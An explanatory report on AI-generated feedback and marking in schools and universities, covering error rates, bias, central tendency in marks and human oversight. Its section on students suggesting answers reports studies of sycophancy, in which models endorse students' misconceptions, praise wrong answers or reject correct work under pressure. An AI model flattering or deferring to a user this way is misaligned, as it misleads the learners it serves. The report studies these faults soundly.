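# Automated feedback in education: errors, bias, misplaced trust and human oversight

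## What automated feedback is and how it is produced

Automated feedback is any comment, hint or mark on student work that software produces. Programs have scored essays since the 1960s, but most automated feedback now comes from large language models (LLMs) such as ChatGPT and Gemini. LLMs are trained on large amounts of text and write by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Students use them to check a draft before handing it in, and some teachers use them to mark. The comments arrive in seconds and are often useful, but they can be wrong or change depending on how the student is described, and the student may have no easy way of telling.

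### A paragraph and a comment

A fourteen-year-old has to explain why the Nazis gained support in Germany, and writes:

> The Treaty of Versailles made Germany pay reparations. People were angry about this. In 1933 Hitler became Chancellor.

The teacher writes underneath: "You've chosen a relevant cause and your date is right. Now show the link. How did anger about reparations turn into votes?"

This is feedback as *The Future of Feedback* (Meyer, Köller and colleagues, 2026) uses the term, because it gives the learner information about current performance against a goal and guidance on closing the gap. The goal here comes from a rubric, the written criteria the teacher uses to judge the work. One line might read "Explains how a cause led to its effect, with evidence (0 to 4 marks)". The paragraph names a cause and an effect but doesn't explain how one led to the other, so a teacher might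 give it 2.

If the student then rewrites the paragraph and nobody records the 2, the comment is formative feedback, which exists to help the student improve and has no effect on a recorded grade. If the 2 goes into the end-of-year grade, the teacher is doing summative assessment, which is marking that counts towards a grade, a qualification or progression. Usage varies, and the Department for Education's *School and college voice* (2026), a survey of teachers and school leaders in England, defined formal or summative assessment by its timing, as any assessment at the end of a topic, unit or year. For software, the consequences matter more than the timing, because a wrong comment on a draft may lead the student to make a bad revision, while a wrong mark can stay on the record.

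### From measured features to written comments

Ellis Page, a former high school English teacher at the University of Connecticut, began work on a program called Project Essay Grade in 1964. The method starts with a stack of essays that people have already marked. The program measures things it can count in each essay, such as the number of words, the number of subordinate clauses, or the length of the words as a stand-in for vocabulary. It then fits an equation of this form:

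score = b₀ + b₁ × (number of words) + b₂ × (number of subordinate clauses) + …

The fitting procedure chooses the weights (the b's) that bring the equation's scores as close as possible to the human ones. To score a new essay, the program makes the same counts and puts them into the same equation, without using the essay's meaning. If the weight on length is 0.01 per word, another hundred words adds a point whatever the words are. Critics later got high scores for deliberate gibberish.

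Computing in the 1960s cost too much for Page's program to be practical, and Page set it aside for about two decades. Commercial scoring arrived in the late 1990s. The Educational Testing Service, a large American test-maker, began using e-rater in 1999 and built a writing service on it that gave students comments as well as scores. Such systems typically drew their comments from a stock of prewritten remarks, each tied to a feature the program could detect. Later developers replaced the simple equation with neural networks, which learn their own features from the marked essays, though the main output was still a score.

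A feature-counting program could flag that the Versailles paragraph is short, but it could not produce a question about how anger turned into votes. A language model can do this without needing marked essays from that school.

### How a language model writes a comment, and where faults enter

Long before the student writes anything, a developer trains the model on a very large collection of text. At each point in a passage, the model estimates P(next token | all tokens so far), the probability of each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) given the tokens before it. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability. Further training on example answers and human ratings makes the model respond to instructions instead of merely continuing a text.

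That collection is not a fair sample of students or of teaching. Some languages, dialects and school systems make up far more of it than others, and it reflects its writers' assumptions about what kind of person writes well. Meyer and colleagues list biases in training data among the new problems AI may bring into feedback. As a result of such biases, a tool may comment differently on the same paragraph when the description of its writer changes. To check for this, someone can run a paired-prompt test, sending the tool the same work several times, changing only the description of the student, and comparing the comments.

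Next, somebody assembles the prompt, the text that the model receives. It usually contains an instruction, the essay question, the rubric and the student's work. The model has no other information except what it learned in training. Suppose the teacher has asked the class to use only the two sources they read that week, and won't cover the Depression until next month. A comment recommending a sentence on unemployment in 1932 would then be historically sound but unsuitable for the assignment. The scholars at the workshop had this kind of problem in mind when they warned of mismatches with local classroom practice.

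The prompt often contains nothing about the student either. A teacher may remember that the student's essay last month only listed dates, and so give some credit to "People were angry about this" as a first attempt to explain a cause. Or the student may have explained the link well in class but run out of time when writing. Some products partly fill this gap by adding course documents or earlier work to the prompt.

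The wording of the instruction also affects the feedback. A teacher who asks for three weaknesses will generally get three, even if the student's paragraph has only one that matters. Asking for an encouraging tone tends to produce praise, whether or not the work deserves it. If a rubric line is as vague as "good explanation", the meaning of "good" comes from the model's training text, along with any skew in that text.

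To write a comment, the model computes probabilities for the next token, and the software picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the comment is complete. The choice usually involves some chance, so the same paragraph can get a different comment each time. The model produces marks in the same way. Page's equation, by contrast, would give an essay the same score every time, and anyone with access to its weights could see why. A model's "2 out of 4" is a likely continuation of the preceding text, and so is any reason the model gives when asked. Such marks may show central tendency bias, in which everything gets a middling mark, so that strong work is marked too low and weak work too high.

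This basic loop has no step that checks a sentence against the facts. The comment "Check your date: Hitler became Chancellor in 1932" contains a factual error, meaning a false statement about the subject or the student's work (the correct year is 1933). The term also covers invented content, often called hallucination, such as a complaint about a sentence the student never wrote. Many current models work through intermediate steps before they answer, and some tools look things up, which can catch errors like the wrong date. The wording of feedback gives little sign of an error, because a model's false sentences can sound as assured as its true ones, whereas a teacher who is unsure of a date will often hedge or check it.

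### How the feedback reaches the student

A student can paste a draft straight into a chatbot for feedback. The teacher sees at most the revised essay, so only the student can catch errors in the feedback, despite having needed help with the subject. The risk is overtrust, which means relying on a tool more than its accuracy warrants.

A school or university can instead provide a tool of its own. The supplier or the school controls the prompt, can add the rubric and course material, and can test the tool on many pieces of work before students use it. Testing matters most for bias, because a comment that would have been different for another student can look reasonable by itself, and only a comparison shows the difference. Once the tool is in use, the student is again the only reader of each comment unless a teacher checks it. In Ipsos' *NPR Education and AI Survey* (2026), 21% of 545 US teachers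 said their school provided AI software for students, and 44% said it provided some for teachers.

In the remaining route, software drafts the feedback and a teacher passes it on to the student. Teacher review means that the teacher reads the feedback before the student sees it and can change or reject it. The teacher knows the course and the student, so they can add what the prompt lacked. The review catches more problems when the teacher reads carefully, but automation bias, a person's tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, makes careful reading less likely. Students may also think the teacher wrote the comments unless there is disclosure, which means telling them that software wrote some or all of the feedback.

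Teachers often produce feedback with the same software that students use. In *From novelty to normal*, Wespieser reports that most teachers in a large panel in England still rely on general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot rather than products made for education. In Walton Family Foundation and Gallup's *Unclear and Unrealistic Expectations Threaten Teacher Retention and Wellbeing* (2026), 58% of 2,069 US public school teachers said they had no guidance on using AI for grading and feedback.

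### How many people use it

Teachers have taken up AI quickly, but mostly for tasks other than marking. The OECD asked teachers in many countries about their use of AI in 2024 through TALIS, its international teacher survey. The National Education Union's *State of education* covers 9,408 teachers in English state schools. The most recent survey is a YouGov poll of 1,033 UK teachers for the trade show Bett, which Kenney describes in *AI use ‘cuts teacher workload but not hours worked’, study suggests*. Where a survey reported the share of AI users who use it for marking, the last column converts this to a share of all teachers.

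| Source | Where and when | Teachers using AI for work | Teachers marking with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD | International, 2024 | about 33% | about 8% |
| National Education Union | England, February 2026 | 76% | 7% |
| Ipsos | US, April–May 2026 | 62% | about 9% (includes written feedback) |
| Kenney | UK, June 2026 | 80% | about 6% |

The countries and questions differ, so the table can't show a trend, but the agreement in the last column is striking given how much the surveys differ on overall use. In English secondary schools, the union's figure for marking rose from 6% to 10% in a year. Wespieser's figure for marking, 46% of teachers who had used AI for schoolwork, doesn't fit with the others. Wespieser also concludes that most use is for tasks other than marking, so it is hard to know what those teachers meant by marking. Use for written comments is even less clear, because the TALIS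 survey combined student feedback and messages to parents in one option. According to Euronews (2025), 31% of AI-using teachers in TALIS generated text for one or the other.

Common Sense Media's *Teens in the AI Era* (2026), a survey of 1,017 Americans aged 13 to 17, found that 70% use AI for schoolwork. Of those users, 40% get feedback from the tool after writing their own answer (about 28% of all teenagers surveyed), and 43% use it to check whether a finished answer is correct. General chatbots are the usual choice for 68% of users, compared with 14% for AI tutors.

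The teenagers' 28% and the teachers' 9% aren't directly comparable, because a secondary student has several teachers, any of whom might mark with AI. Still, direct use is clearly not rare, and it is the route with the fewest people who could catch a mistake.

Other surveys show how quickly students' use of AI for schoolwork has spread, but they do not measure its use for feedback separately. eSchool News (2026) reported RAND data showing that the share of US students from middle school to college who used AI for homework rose from 48% to 62% between May and December 2025. *Student Generative AI Survey 2026* (Stephenson and Armstrong, 2026) found that 94% of 1,054 UK undergraduates had used generative AI to help with assessed work, but its list of uses did not include getting comments on a draft.

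Young people still ask adults for help. In Common Sense Media's schoolwork survey, 26% of teenagers said that when stuck they usually turn first to a teacher or parent, compared with 10% who chose an AI tool. But *Kids Are Turning to AI Before Adults for Homework Help* (Prothero, 2026) describes another of the organisation's surveys, in which nearly a quarter of 9- to 17-year-olds said they would turn to a chatbot for help with schoolwork before a trusted adult.

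### Why schools and universities want it

The most obvious reason to use automated feedback is speed, because a student can use a comment to revise a paragraph while still working on it. In Stephenson and Armstrong's survey, 38% of undergraduates gave instant support as a reason to use AI, and one wrote, "I can ask as many times as I want without being turned away."

Teachers have to ration their comments. A teacher with five classes of thirty who spends five minutes on each piece needs twelve and a half hours for a single round. The comments that take longest to write also seem to help most. Meyer and colleagues cite meta-analyses in which explanations, hints and worked examples did more for learning than telling students whether they were right, though some of the scholars cautioned that the underlying studies may be too small or biased. Software could give that kind of feedback on every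 draft. The argument for it only requires the software's comments to be better than none, which is what many drafts get now. They don't have to match a good teacher's, a comparison researchers have made across 41 studies.

The Walton Family Foundation and Gallup (2025) argue that teachers can spend the time AI saves them on more meaningful feedback. The workshop scholars hoped for something similar but called human oversight indispensable. *Teachers Using AI Say It Frees Up Time for What Matters Most* (Brenan, 2026) reports that 64% of US school educators who used AI said it freed time for the parts of the job that matter most to them. In the YouGov poll, 51% of teachers who used AI said it eased their workload, but only 35% worked fewer hours.

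These savings come from AI use of every kind, and marking is a small part of it. Among the teachers in the Ipsos survey who use AI, 69% had made classroom materials with it and 15% had used it to grade or write feedback. Checking comments on thirty essays takes longer than checking a quiz, because the teacher has to read each essay to know whether the comments are right. In Wespieser's data, 35% of teachers who don't use AI believe it won't save time because the output needs checking.

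## Checking whether written comments are correct

A tool that comments accurately on algebra may do badly on law, so results from someone else's course are only a rough guide. A school or university can find out more by piloting the tool on its own students' work, having people who know the subject read every comment, and counting the errors by type.

### Collecting and classifying comments

The pilot needs real student work because students answer in ways that test designers wouldn't think of. *GenAI and the Mirage of Personalised Learning for All* (Alimardani and Jane, 2025) describes a law tutor whose developers tested it on many possible answers before each class, sometimes changing its instructions more than 20 times. Two students then gave their answers in an order the developers hadn't tried, and the tutor approved an answer it should have corrected. The sample should include plenty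 of weak work and some correct answers in an unexpected form.

*Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (AlGhamdi, 2026) offers a simple, reusable scheme for classifying comments. The expert first checks whether the student earned full marks on the question. If so, the comment only has to confirm the answer and say why it is right. If the student lost marks, the comment has to explain what went wrong. Either way, the expert labels it accurate, partly accurate (it points to the right area but contains a real mistake) or inaccurate. Counting the two cases separately matters because confirming a right answer is easier than diagnosing a wrong one, so a class of strong students would make almost any tool look accurate.

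It also helps to record whether each bad comment gets a fact about the subject wrong, gets a fact about the student's work wrong, rejects a correct answer, or praises a wrong one.

Omissions are harder to count, because every sentence of a comment can be true while the comment misses the main problem. "You could say more about reparations" is a fair remark on the Versailles paragraph, but it doesn't help a student who hasn't explained how anger turned into votes. *Beyond Score Accuracy* (2026) suggests this is common. University instructors pointed out conceptual errors in 15.0% of their comments, while the language models did so in 4.8% to 7.4% of theirs and tended to list missing content instead. The models' comments were also less than half as long, which may explain part of the gap. An expert who writes down the main problem before reading the tool's comment will find omissions more easily.

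### Obvious errors and plausible ones

In January 2024, students on an introductory statistics course at LMU Munich took a mock exam on StudyLabs, an online platform. The platform sent each answer to GPT-4 (the version released in June 2023), along with the question, the scoring guidelines and the instructors' solution, and GPT-4 wrote a comment in German. In *Can We Trust LLMs as a Tutor for Our Students?*, Herklotz, Ippisch and Haensch (2025) checked all 2,389 comments that 70 students received on 38 questions. They found at least one error in 167 of them, or 7%, even though GPT-4 had been given the correct answers.

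The authors counted anything that might confuse a first-semester student, down to a single mistranslated word, so the 7% includes some trivial slips. It may also exclude some errors, because one author read every comment but the second checked only those the first had flagged. In a pilot, two experts should classify at least part of the sample separately and then compare their results.

Of the 167 faulty comments, 137 were on students' wrong answers. About 11% of all comments on wrong answers were faulty, compared with under 3% of those on correct answers.

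| What went wrong | Faulty comments |
|---|---|
| Used the figures from an earlier table instead of the new one | 34 |
| Treated a yes/no variable (any children in the household) as the number of children | 30 |
| Showed one formula for the chi-squared statistic and explained a different one | 14 |
| Objected to "0.3021 euros" where the solution said "30 cents" | 10 |
| Confused ordered categories with unordered ones | 8 |
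| Implied that Spearman's correlation is only for continuous measurements | 6 |

Herklotz and colleagues sort errors by how easily a student could detect them. Most students would see that 0.3021 euros and 30 cents are the same answer, or that a comment about birds and fish is irrelevant to a question about cats and dogs. Such errors frustrate students and waste their time, though a student who was unsure of the answer might still believe them. The researchers worry more about wrong explanations that sound like ordinary teaching. For example, Spearman's correlation works on ranked data, such as ratings from poor to excellent, but a beginner would have no reason to doubt a comment saying that it needs continuous measurements.

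One comment on the household question gave the right answer with a wrong explanation. Students had to predict a family's holiday spending from a formula in which the variable for children was 1 if the household had any and 0 if it had none. The comment's method was to multiply the coefficient by 2, for two children, and it gave the result as 945.36 euros. That figure comes from multiplying by 1, which is the correct method. Multiplying by 2 gives 878.64. A student who compared only the final numbers would have missed the error, and so would an expert who checked only the verdict.

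The errors were also concentrated in certain questions. Thirteen questions produced no faulty comments, while the table question and the household question produced 64 between them. A pilot that records errors by question can identify where they are concentrated, and rewording these questions or adding a line to the prompt may then remove many errors at once. Student satisfaction ratings would not have identified these questions. In the end-of-course survey, 93% of respondents rated the comments as useful, but this is little evidence of whether they had noticed the errors.

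### Errors in a conversation

A chat tutor is harder to check than one that writes a single comment, because each reply depends on everything the student has typed. Alimardani and Jane built a chat tutor, SmartTest, for a criminal law course at the University of Wollongong in Australia. They tested it in five rounds in the second half of 2023, using the same version of GPT-4 as in Munich. A hidden prompt contained the questions, an answer guide and an instruction to give hints instead of answers. Between 26 and 43 students took part in each round, for up to ten minutes.

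In the first three rounds, students worked through a hypothetical case, arguing points such as whether the prosecution could prove an offence. Between 40% and 54% of these conversations contained at least one inaccurate, confusing or wrong reply. The last two rounds used short questions, and the share fell to 27% and then to 6% (2 conversations out of 32). The prompts had improved by then, but part of the drop came from asking students for shorter answers, which in the final round were expected to be only a few words long.

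Alimardani and Jane counted it as an error when SmartTest praised a wrong or partial answer, even if it then gave the right one, because a student may stop reading at the praise. SmartTest had just asked one student about sentence reductions for a guilty plea when the student typed "yay" in response to earlier praise. It told the student that this was absolutely correct. Both errors in the final round concerned a question whose answer was "specific deterrence" and "rehabilitation". Two students answered "rehabilitation" first and then "deterrence", and SmartTest accepted "deterrence" without "specific". When other students began with "deterrence", it corrected them or asked them to try again.

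These percentages are far higher than Munich's 7%, but they are shares of whole conversations. If a conversation has ten replies and each has a 5% chance of being faulty, about 40% of conversations will contain a fault. Error rates for two tools can be compared only if they count the same thing.

In a later test, six newer OpenAI models, dating from April 2024 to February 2025, each wrote the next reply three times in five conversations that GPT-4 had handled badly. On a five-point scale, five of the six scored higher on average than GPT-4. GPT-4o scored 2.0 points higher and GPT-4.5 scored 1.9 points higher, while o1-mini scored 0.7 points lower. No model improved on GPT-4 in all five conversations, and o3-mini's three attempts at one of them differed by 3.5 points. The authors conclude that a newer model is not necessarily a better tutor. That conclusion is reasonable, but five conversations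 chosen because GPT-4 handled them badly cannot show how often the newer models go wrong, and all of these models are now well behind the current ones. Schools should still repeat the pilot when the supplier changes the model.

Checking comments takes time. The two developers of SmartTest say in the University of Wollongong's *Researchers created a chatbot to help teach a university law class* that the effort of getting it to work casts doubt on its value to teachers who are already short of time.

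### When the student suggests an answer

Students often ask a tool to check an answer they already have in mind. A question like "Is it C?" hints at the answer the student expects, and models tend to follow such hints. This tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong is called sycophancy.

Arvin (2025), in *Check My Work?*, tested five OpenAI models from 2024 and 2025 on 14,042 multiple-choice questions from a standard test set. Each model saw every question in five versions. One had no hint. In two others, the student asked "Is it…?" and named either the right answer or a wrong one. In the remaining two, the student couldn't decide between two options, and only one of these versions included the right answer.

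The smallest model, GPT-4.1-nano, got 68% of the questions right without a hint. Its accuracy rose by up to 15 percentage points when the student mentioned the right answer and fell by up to 15 when the student mentioned only wrong ones. The total swing was about 30 points, compared with about 8 for the larger GPT-4o. On one question, GPT-4.1-nano at first gave the correct option, B, a probability of 63.7% and C only 20.7%. When the student asked about C, the probability of C rose to 98.9%.

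The models had to reply with a single letter and could not work through the problem first, so hints may have less effect on a full written comment. The direction of the effect is still worrying for teaching, because a student who already knows the answer gets more accurate help than one who has misunderstood.

More recent models also give way when students press them. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk*, wrote short synthetic dialogues in which a student states a misconception, the tutor replies, and the student pushes back. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each endorsed or blurred the misconception in about 14% of cases. GPT-5.2 gave way most often to pleas such as "please don't tell me I'm wrong" (18%) and to claims that the student's notes contradicted the tutor (17%). Claude gave way most often when the student defended the mistake with jargon too advanced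 for an introductory course (18%).

Their results are also a reason not to leave the checking to another language model. The two models judged all the replies, and people then reviewed the cases where the models disagreed. GPT-5.2 had found no sycophancy in its own replies, but the final count was 322. It also missed most of the sycophancy in Claude's replies, so it seems to have been lenient in general, not just when judging its own. People also checked 98 replies that both models had passed and reversed the verdict on 10.

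Models can also wrongly agree with a student who doubts correct work. In *TrussTutor-Bench*, Apostolakis, Jahedazad and colleagues (2026) gave thirteen models flawless solutions to engineering problems. The student in the prompt insisted that the work was wrong, said that friends, the professor and the answer key all disagreed with it, and asked where the mistake was. On problems they had solved themselves, the models rejected the correct work in 1.6% to 50.0% of cases, depending on the model. The experiment did not test a neutral question, so some of these rejections may reflect a general tendency to find fault.

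A pilot can test for all this by resubmitting part of the sample with the student's opinion added, once confident and once doubtful. The verdict on the work should stay the same.

### Error rates in 2026

*AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (2026) cites older studies in which AI feedback failed 30% to 50% of the time in mathematics, programming and dentistry. Those figures are out of date for questions with a definite answer. Apostolakis and colleagues tested models on 200 problems about trusses, the frameworks of bars that hold up bridges and roofs. The best model solved 97.0% of them and the weakest 64.5%. They cite an earlier evaluation in which GPT-4 correctly answered only 14% of the questions on this branch of mechanics in a set from an engineering exam. When they planted a single error in a student's solution and the student asked only whether the work was correct, each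 of the thirteen models caught between 90.4% and 100% of the errors. However, real students' mistakes are messier than planted ones, and the study did not score the models' explanations.

AlGhamdi's study is closer to what a school would do in a pilot. In April 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 commented on a handwritten computer graphics exam at King Abdulaziz University in Jeddah, which students had answered in a mixture of Arabic and English. AlGhamdi, who teaches the course, then classified 400 comments on 20 students' papers and found 380 accurate, 13 partly accurate and 7 inaccurate. Comments on answers that had lost marks were faulty 7% of the time, compared with 2% for answers with full marks. This is the same pattern as in Munich, but with lower error rates.

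Twelve of the 20 faulty comments were on one question, which asked for drawings. Only 8 of that question's 20 comments were accurate, and notes that students had written beside their drawings sometimes misled the tool. On the other questions, 98% of the comments were accurate. That is a very good result for handwriting in two languages, although it comes from one exam and was judged by one reader, who had also written the questions and the marking scheme. A teacher could reasonably use such a tool for the written answers and comment on the drawings personally.

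Automated systems still have difficulty detecting faulty reasoning behind a correct answer. Asked for (−8) − (−5), a student might write that 8 minus 5 is 3 and that the answer must be negative because the question has negatives in it. This gives the right answer, −3, but the same rule gives the wrong answer for (−5) − (−8). Imran and Bulathwela (2026), in *Catching The Correct Answer Trap*, collected 61 real answers of this kind from Eedi, a mathematics platform. Gemini 3 Flash detected the misconception in 84% of them, while a small model trained for the task did so in 57%. Gemini also wrongly flagged 6% of the answers whose reasoning was sound. Because only 1.6% of answers had this kind of flawed reasoning, Gemini produced about four false alarms for every real detection. Two questions accounted for 71% of the cases in the full data set, and a teacher could fix both by choosing numbers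 for which the faulty rule gives a wrong answer.

### How errors add up, and how many comments to check

Even a low error rate matters when students receive many comments. Suppose each comment has the same chance *p* of being wrong, whatever happens with the others. The chance that *n* comments are all correct is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one error is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If 0.1% of comments are wrong, a student who receives 50 has about a 5% chance of getting at least one wrong comment. At the 5% error rate AlGhamdi found, a student who receives 20 has a 64% chance. The Munich students received an average of 34 comments each, of which 2.4 were faulty.

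Even very accurate tools produce some errors over a year. *Maybe LLM tutors might be able to work*, by the assessment organisation No More Marking, starts from the 0.14% error rate in a trial where people supervised Google's LearnLM tutor. With 50 messages a lesson, five lessons a week and 35 weeks of school, a student would encounter about 12 errors in one subject.

The same formula shows how large a pilot has to be. Suppose 2% of a tool's comments are wrong and the school wants a 95% chance of seeing at least one of them. It needs 1 − 0.98ⁿ to be at least 0.95, which gives

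*n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.98 ≈ 148.3

and so 149 comments. At three minutes each, that takes an expert about seven and a half hours. Someone who tries the tool on 30 pieces of work and finds nothing wrong has learned much less, because a tool with a 2% error rate would pass that test more than half the time.

Finding no errors in 149 comments suggests that the error rate is below 2%, but it could still be 1%. Finding three errors would put the estimate at 2%, with a plausible range from about 0.5% to 6%. To have the same 95% chance of finding at least one error when only 0.1% of comments are wrong, the experts would have to read 2,995 comments, which would take about 150 hours. Few schools could do that alone, but a supplier or a group of universities could.

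These calculations assume that errors are scattered at random, but in Munich and Jeddah they were not. If all 149 comments concern one question, they reveal little about the rest of the course, so the sample should cover many questions and many students. A school that wants this level of assurance about comments on wrong answers needs to check 149 such comments, and comments on correct answers don't count towards that total.

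## Checking whether marks and judgements of quality are sound

Students use a mark to judge how good their work is, so a mark is feedback even without a comment. A student may hand in a draft unchanged if it gets 65 but start again if it gets 48. If the teacher would have given the draft 50, a mark of 65 does harm even though it contains no false statement. Counting errors, which works for comments, therefore doesn't work for marks. The only way to check marks is to compare them with those given by people who know the subject, and the result depends heavily on what one compares.

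### Six essays with the right average

Suppose a lecturer and an AI tool each give six essays a mark out of 100. At UK universities, 70 or more is a first, 60 to 69 an upper second (2:1), 50 to 59 a lower second (2:2) and 40 to 49 a third.

| Essay | Lecturer | Tool | Difference | Same class? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45 (third) | 54 (2:2) | +9 | No |
| B | 55 (2:2) | 59 (2:2) | +4 | Yes |
| C | 60 (2:1) | 61 (2:1) | +1 | Yes |
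| D | 64 (2:1) | 63 (2:1) | −1 | Yes |
| E | 70 (first) | 66 (2:1) | −4 | No |
| F | 78 (first) | 69 (2:1) | −9 | No |
| Average | 62 | 62 | 0 | 3 of 6 |

The tool puts a third-class essay in a higher class and both firsts in a lower one, a pattern called central tendency bias. Its marks are wrong by 4.7 on average, counting errors in either direction. A department that compared only the average marks would find no error, because the marks that are too high and too low cancel out.

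The tool did put the essays in the right order. Spearman's rank correlation measures this on a scale from 1 (the same order) through 0 (no relation) to −1 (the reverse order), and here it is 1. When the order is right, a squeezed scale is easy to repair. The lecturer's marks are 2.18 times as spread out as the tool's, as measured by the standard deviation, so one can stretch the tool's marks away from the average:

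corrected mark = 62 + 2.18 × (tool's mark − 62)

This gives 45, 55, 60, 64, 71 and 77, and all six essays are now in the right class.

No such formula can correct marks that rank the work in the wrong order. Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, give the example of five essays that deserve 12, 14, 16, 18 and 20. A marker who gives those same marks in reverse order gets the average and the spread exactly right, but the rank correlation is −1.

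### Psychology essays at three universities

A team led by the University of Cambridge looked for these problems in real student work. For OpRaise's *AI in University Assessment*, published in May 2026, 125 students volunteered 761 psychology essays they had written for coursework and exams between 2022 and 2025. Examiners had already marked the essays in the normal way, and the researchers had the models Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash mark them again.

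The researchers tried 27 prompts on each model, covering every combination of three choices with three options each. The prompt included no rubric, the grade boundaries or the full rubric. It left out the usual distribution of marks, included it, or included it with an instruction to counteract the bias towards the middle. The model had to give a mark directly, judge each criterion first, or choose the class and then a mark within it. The researchers chose the best prompt for each model using 153 of the essays, applied it to all 761, and combined the three models' marks into a weighted average. Because the final results include those 153 essays, they may make the models look slightly better than they are.

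| University | Essays | Same class as examiner | Average difference in marks | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 133 | 63% | 5.2 | 0.65 |
| Nottingham | 172 | 53% | 5.2 | 0.50 |
| Manchester Metropolitan | 456 | 35% | 8.3 | 0.36 |

Two examiners often disagree about an essay too, and OpRaise judged the Cambridge result to be close to what one would expect between two people. The results at the other two universities fell short of that. The University of Cambridge's *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays* suggests that the range of marks explains the difference. The range was narrowest at Cambridge, where students wrote all the essays in exam halls, and widest at Manchester Metropolitan, where all the essays were coursework. This can only be part of the explanation, because a narrow range makes it easier to give essays the right class but usually makes it harder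 to rank them correctly, and the ranking was also best at Cambridge. A university can't assume that another university's result will hold for its own essays.

When the researchers had the models mark 100 essays repeatedly over five days, Gemini gave identical marks 99% of the time, Claude 98% and GPT-5.4 84%. The models also agreed with each other more than with the examiners, though all three chose the same class for only 56% of essays. Checking a mark by asking the same model again or asking a second model is therefore unreliable, because the models tend to make the same mistakes.

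Every model showed central tendency bias. On average, the models gave several marks fewer than examiners to essays that examiners had marked at 75, and several more to those marked at 50. None of the prompts fixed this. A second examiner would also, on average, give a little less to an essay marked at 75, because it got that mark partly for its quality and partly because the first examiner happened to like it. The stronger evidence of bias is that the models' marks had only 47% to 82% of the examiners' spread, whereas a second examiner's marks would be about as spread out as the first's.

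### Rewarding style

OpRaise also measured the essays' length, range of vocabulary, sentence complexity and use of connecting words. All four had almost no relationship with the examiners' marks but a small, statistically significant one with the models' marks, which was strongest for range of vocabulary.

The old feature-counting programs had this weakness too, and No More Marking's *What do you prefer* points out that students have a reason to write reams of nonsense once they know that length raises marks. In 2014, Les Perelman, a former director of writing at MIT, and a group of students built the BABEL generator, which turned up to three keywords into grammatical but meaningless essays full of long words. Commercial scoring software gave the essays high marks. The effects OpRaise found are much weaker and come from essays that students wrote in earnest, so they don't show that a modern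 language model would give gibberish high marks. They do suggest that a plainly written essay with a good argument may get a lower mark than it deserves.

Automated marking tools don't always favour longer essays. In *LLMs Do Not Grade Essays Like Humans*, Mathew, Taher and colleagues (2026) had six GPT and Llama models score 5,269 essays by school pupils and by undergraduates learning English. The models tended to overrate short, undeveloped essays and to mark down longer, well-developed ones for small spelling and grammar mistakes. A school needs to check whether its own tool favours shorter or longer essays, for example by plotting the difference between the tool's mark and the teacher's against word count.

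### What staff and students said about it

Alongside the marking tests, OpRaise held nine focus groups of about an hour each with 14 staff and 11 students. Participants saw feedback from people and from models. The models had written three to eight times as much as the examiners, who averaged 100 to 200 words. When the two were the same length, participants found it hard to tell them apart. After learning who had written what, some preferred the longer, more detailed feedback, while others said it might put them off.

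Staff and students objected to AI marking mainly for reasons that more accurate models would not address. They described marking as part of a "social contract", in which students put effort into an essay and someone who matters to them takes it seriously. Some students said they would feel "cheated" if AI marked their work. A member of staff at Manchester Metropolitan pointed out that the software has no access to the lecturer's conversations with the student.

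Participants tolerated differences between human markers, and many welcomed them as a sign of real judgement, but they were less tolerant of differences involving a machine. Trust was already low. Some staff suspected that universities would use AI to cut jobs, and some participants thought people might trust the same software more if it were called a "specialised marking tool". The focus groups included only 25 people, all discussing psychology degrees, so they can't establish how common these objections are.

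Staff, students and the project's advisory board all wanted a person to decide the final mark. The board thought AI could be useful as a second reader, with the essay going back to a human examiner if the two marks differed widely. These views do not show whether teachers would correct a wrong mark.

### Can a student ask for a predicted mark?

A student may also ask a chatbot what mark a draft would get. Kay, Rutherford and colleagues (2026) tested this use in *Can GenAI be trained to mimic human markers of extended written assignments*. They had ChatGPT-4o and GPT-5.1 Instant mark 50 first-year bioscience essays of about 1,500 words on seven criteria, then combined the seven marks into an overall mark for each essay.

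The lecturers' average mark was 66.1. GPT-4o's average was 1.2 marks higher when it was given only the rubric and the essay, a difference small enough to be due to chance. But on individual essays, across both models and all the prompts, the models' overall marks ranged from 24 below the lecturer's to 21 above. Their marks for organisation, one of the seven criteria, ranged from 37 below to 40 above.

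Kay and colleagues estimate that the models would give about 66 to an essay with a human mark of 50, and about 67 to one with a human mark of 80, so a gap of thirty marks almost disappears. The formula that worked for the six essays would be useless here, because the models' overall marks typically varied by about two points when they marked the same essay again. Stretching a one-point gap back to thirty would also stretch that variation to dozens of marks.

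When the researchers gave the models one essay after another in the same chat, both models' average marks rose to about 73 and the marks were bunched most tightly. The researchers could not explain why, but starting a new chat for each essay is an easy precaution. Showing the models the lecturers' marks, with or without their comments, improved results modestly and inconsistently.

Only one lecturer had marked each essay, and the researchers had deliberately included essays with unusually high and low marks. Both exaggerate the drift towards the middle that any second marker would show. But unreliable human marks can't be the whole explanation, because models also do badly where people agree. On the school essays that Mathew and colleagues used, two human raters reached an agreement score of 0.72, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Large disagreements lower the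 score more than small ones. No model scored above about 0.3 with either rater. The models included GPT-3.5, GPT-4.1, GPT-5 mini and three generations of Llama, so several were small or already old.

Mathew and colleagues also found that the models' comments matched their marks, with more praise for essays they had scored highly and more criticism for the rest. A teacher therefore cannot use a matching comment to check whether the mark is right.

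### Why clear criteria help

Automated marking works much better when the task leaves less room for interpretation. Yeadon and colleagues tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Grok 4.1 on several kinds of physics work at Durham University. Only the first three could read images, so only they marked the plots.

| Work | Number of items | Rank correlation with human markers |
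|---|---|---|
| School and textbook questions, no solution given | 1,151 | 0.72 to 0.85 |
| The same questions, correct solution given | 1,151 | 0.82 to 0.89 |
| University exam questions, no solution given | 771 | 0.61 to 0.69 |
| Scientific plots | 1,400 | 0.84 to 0.91 |
| Short essays, no mark scheme given | 275 (in 55 scripts) | −0.01 to 0.15 |

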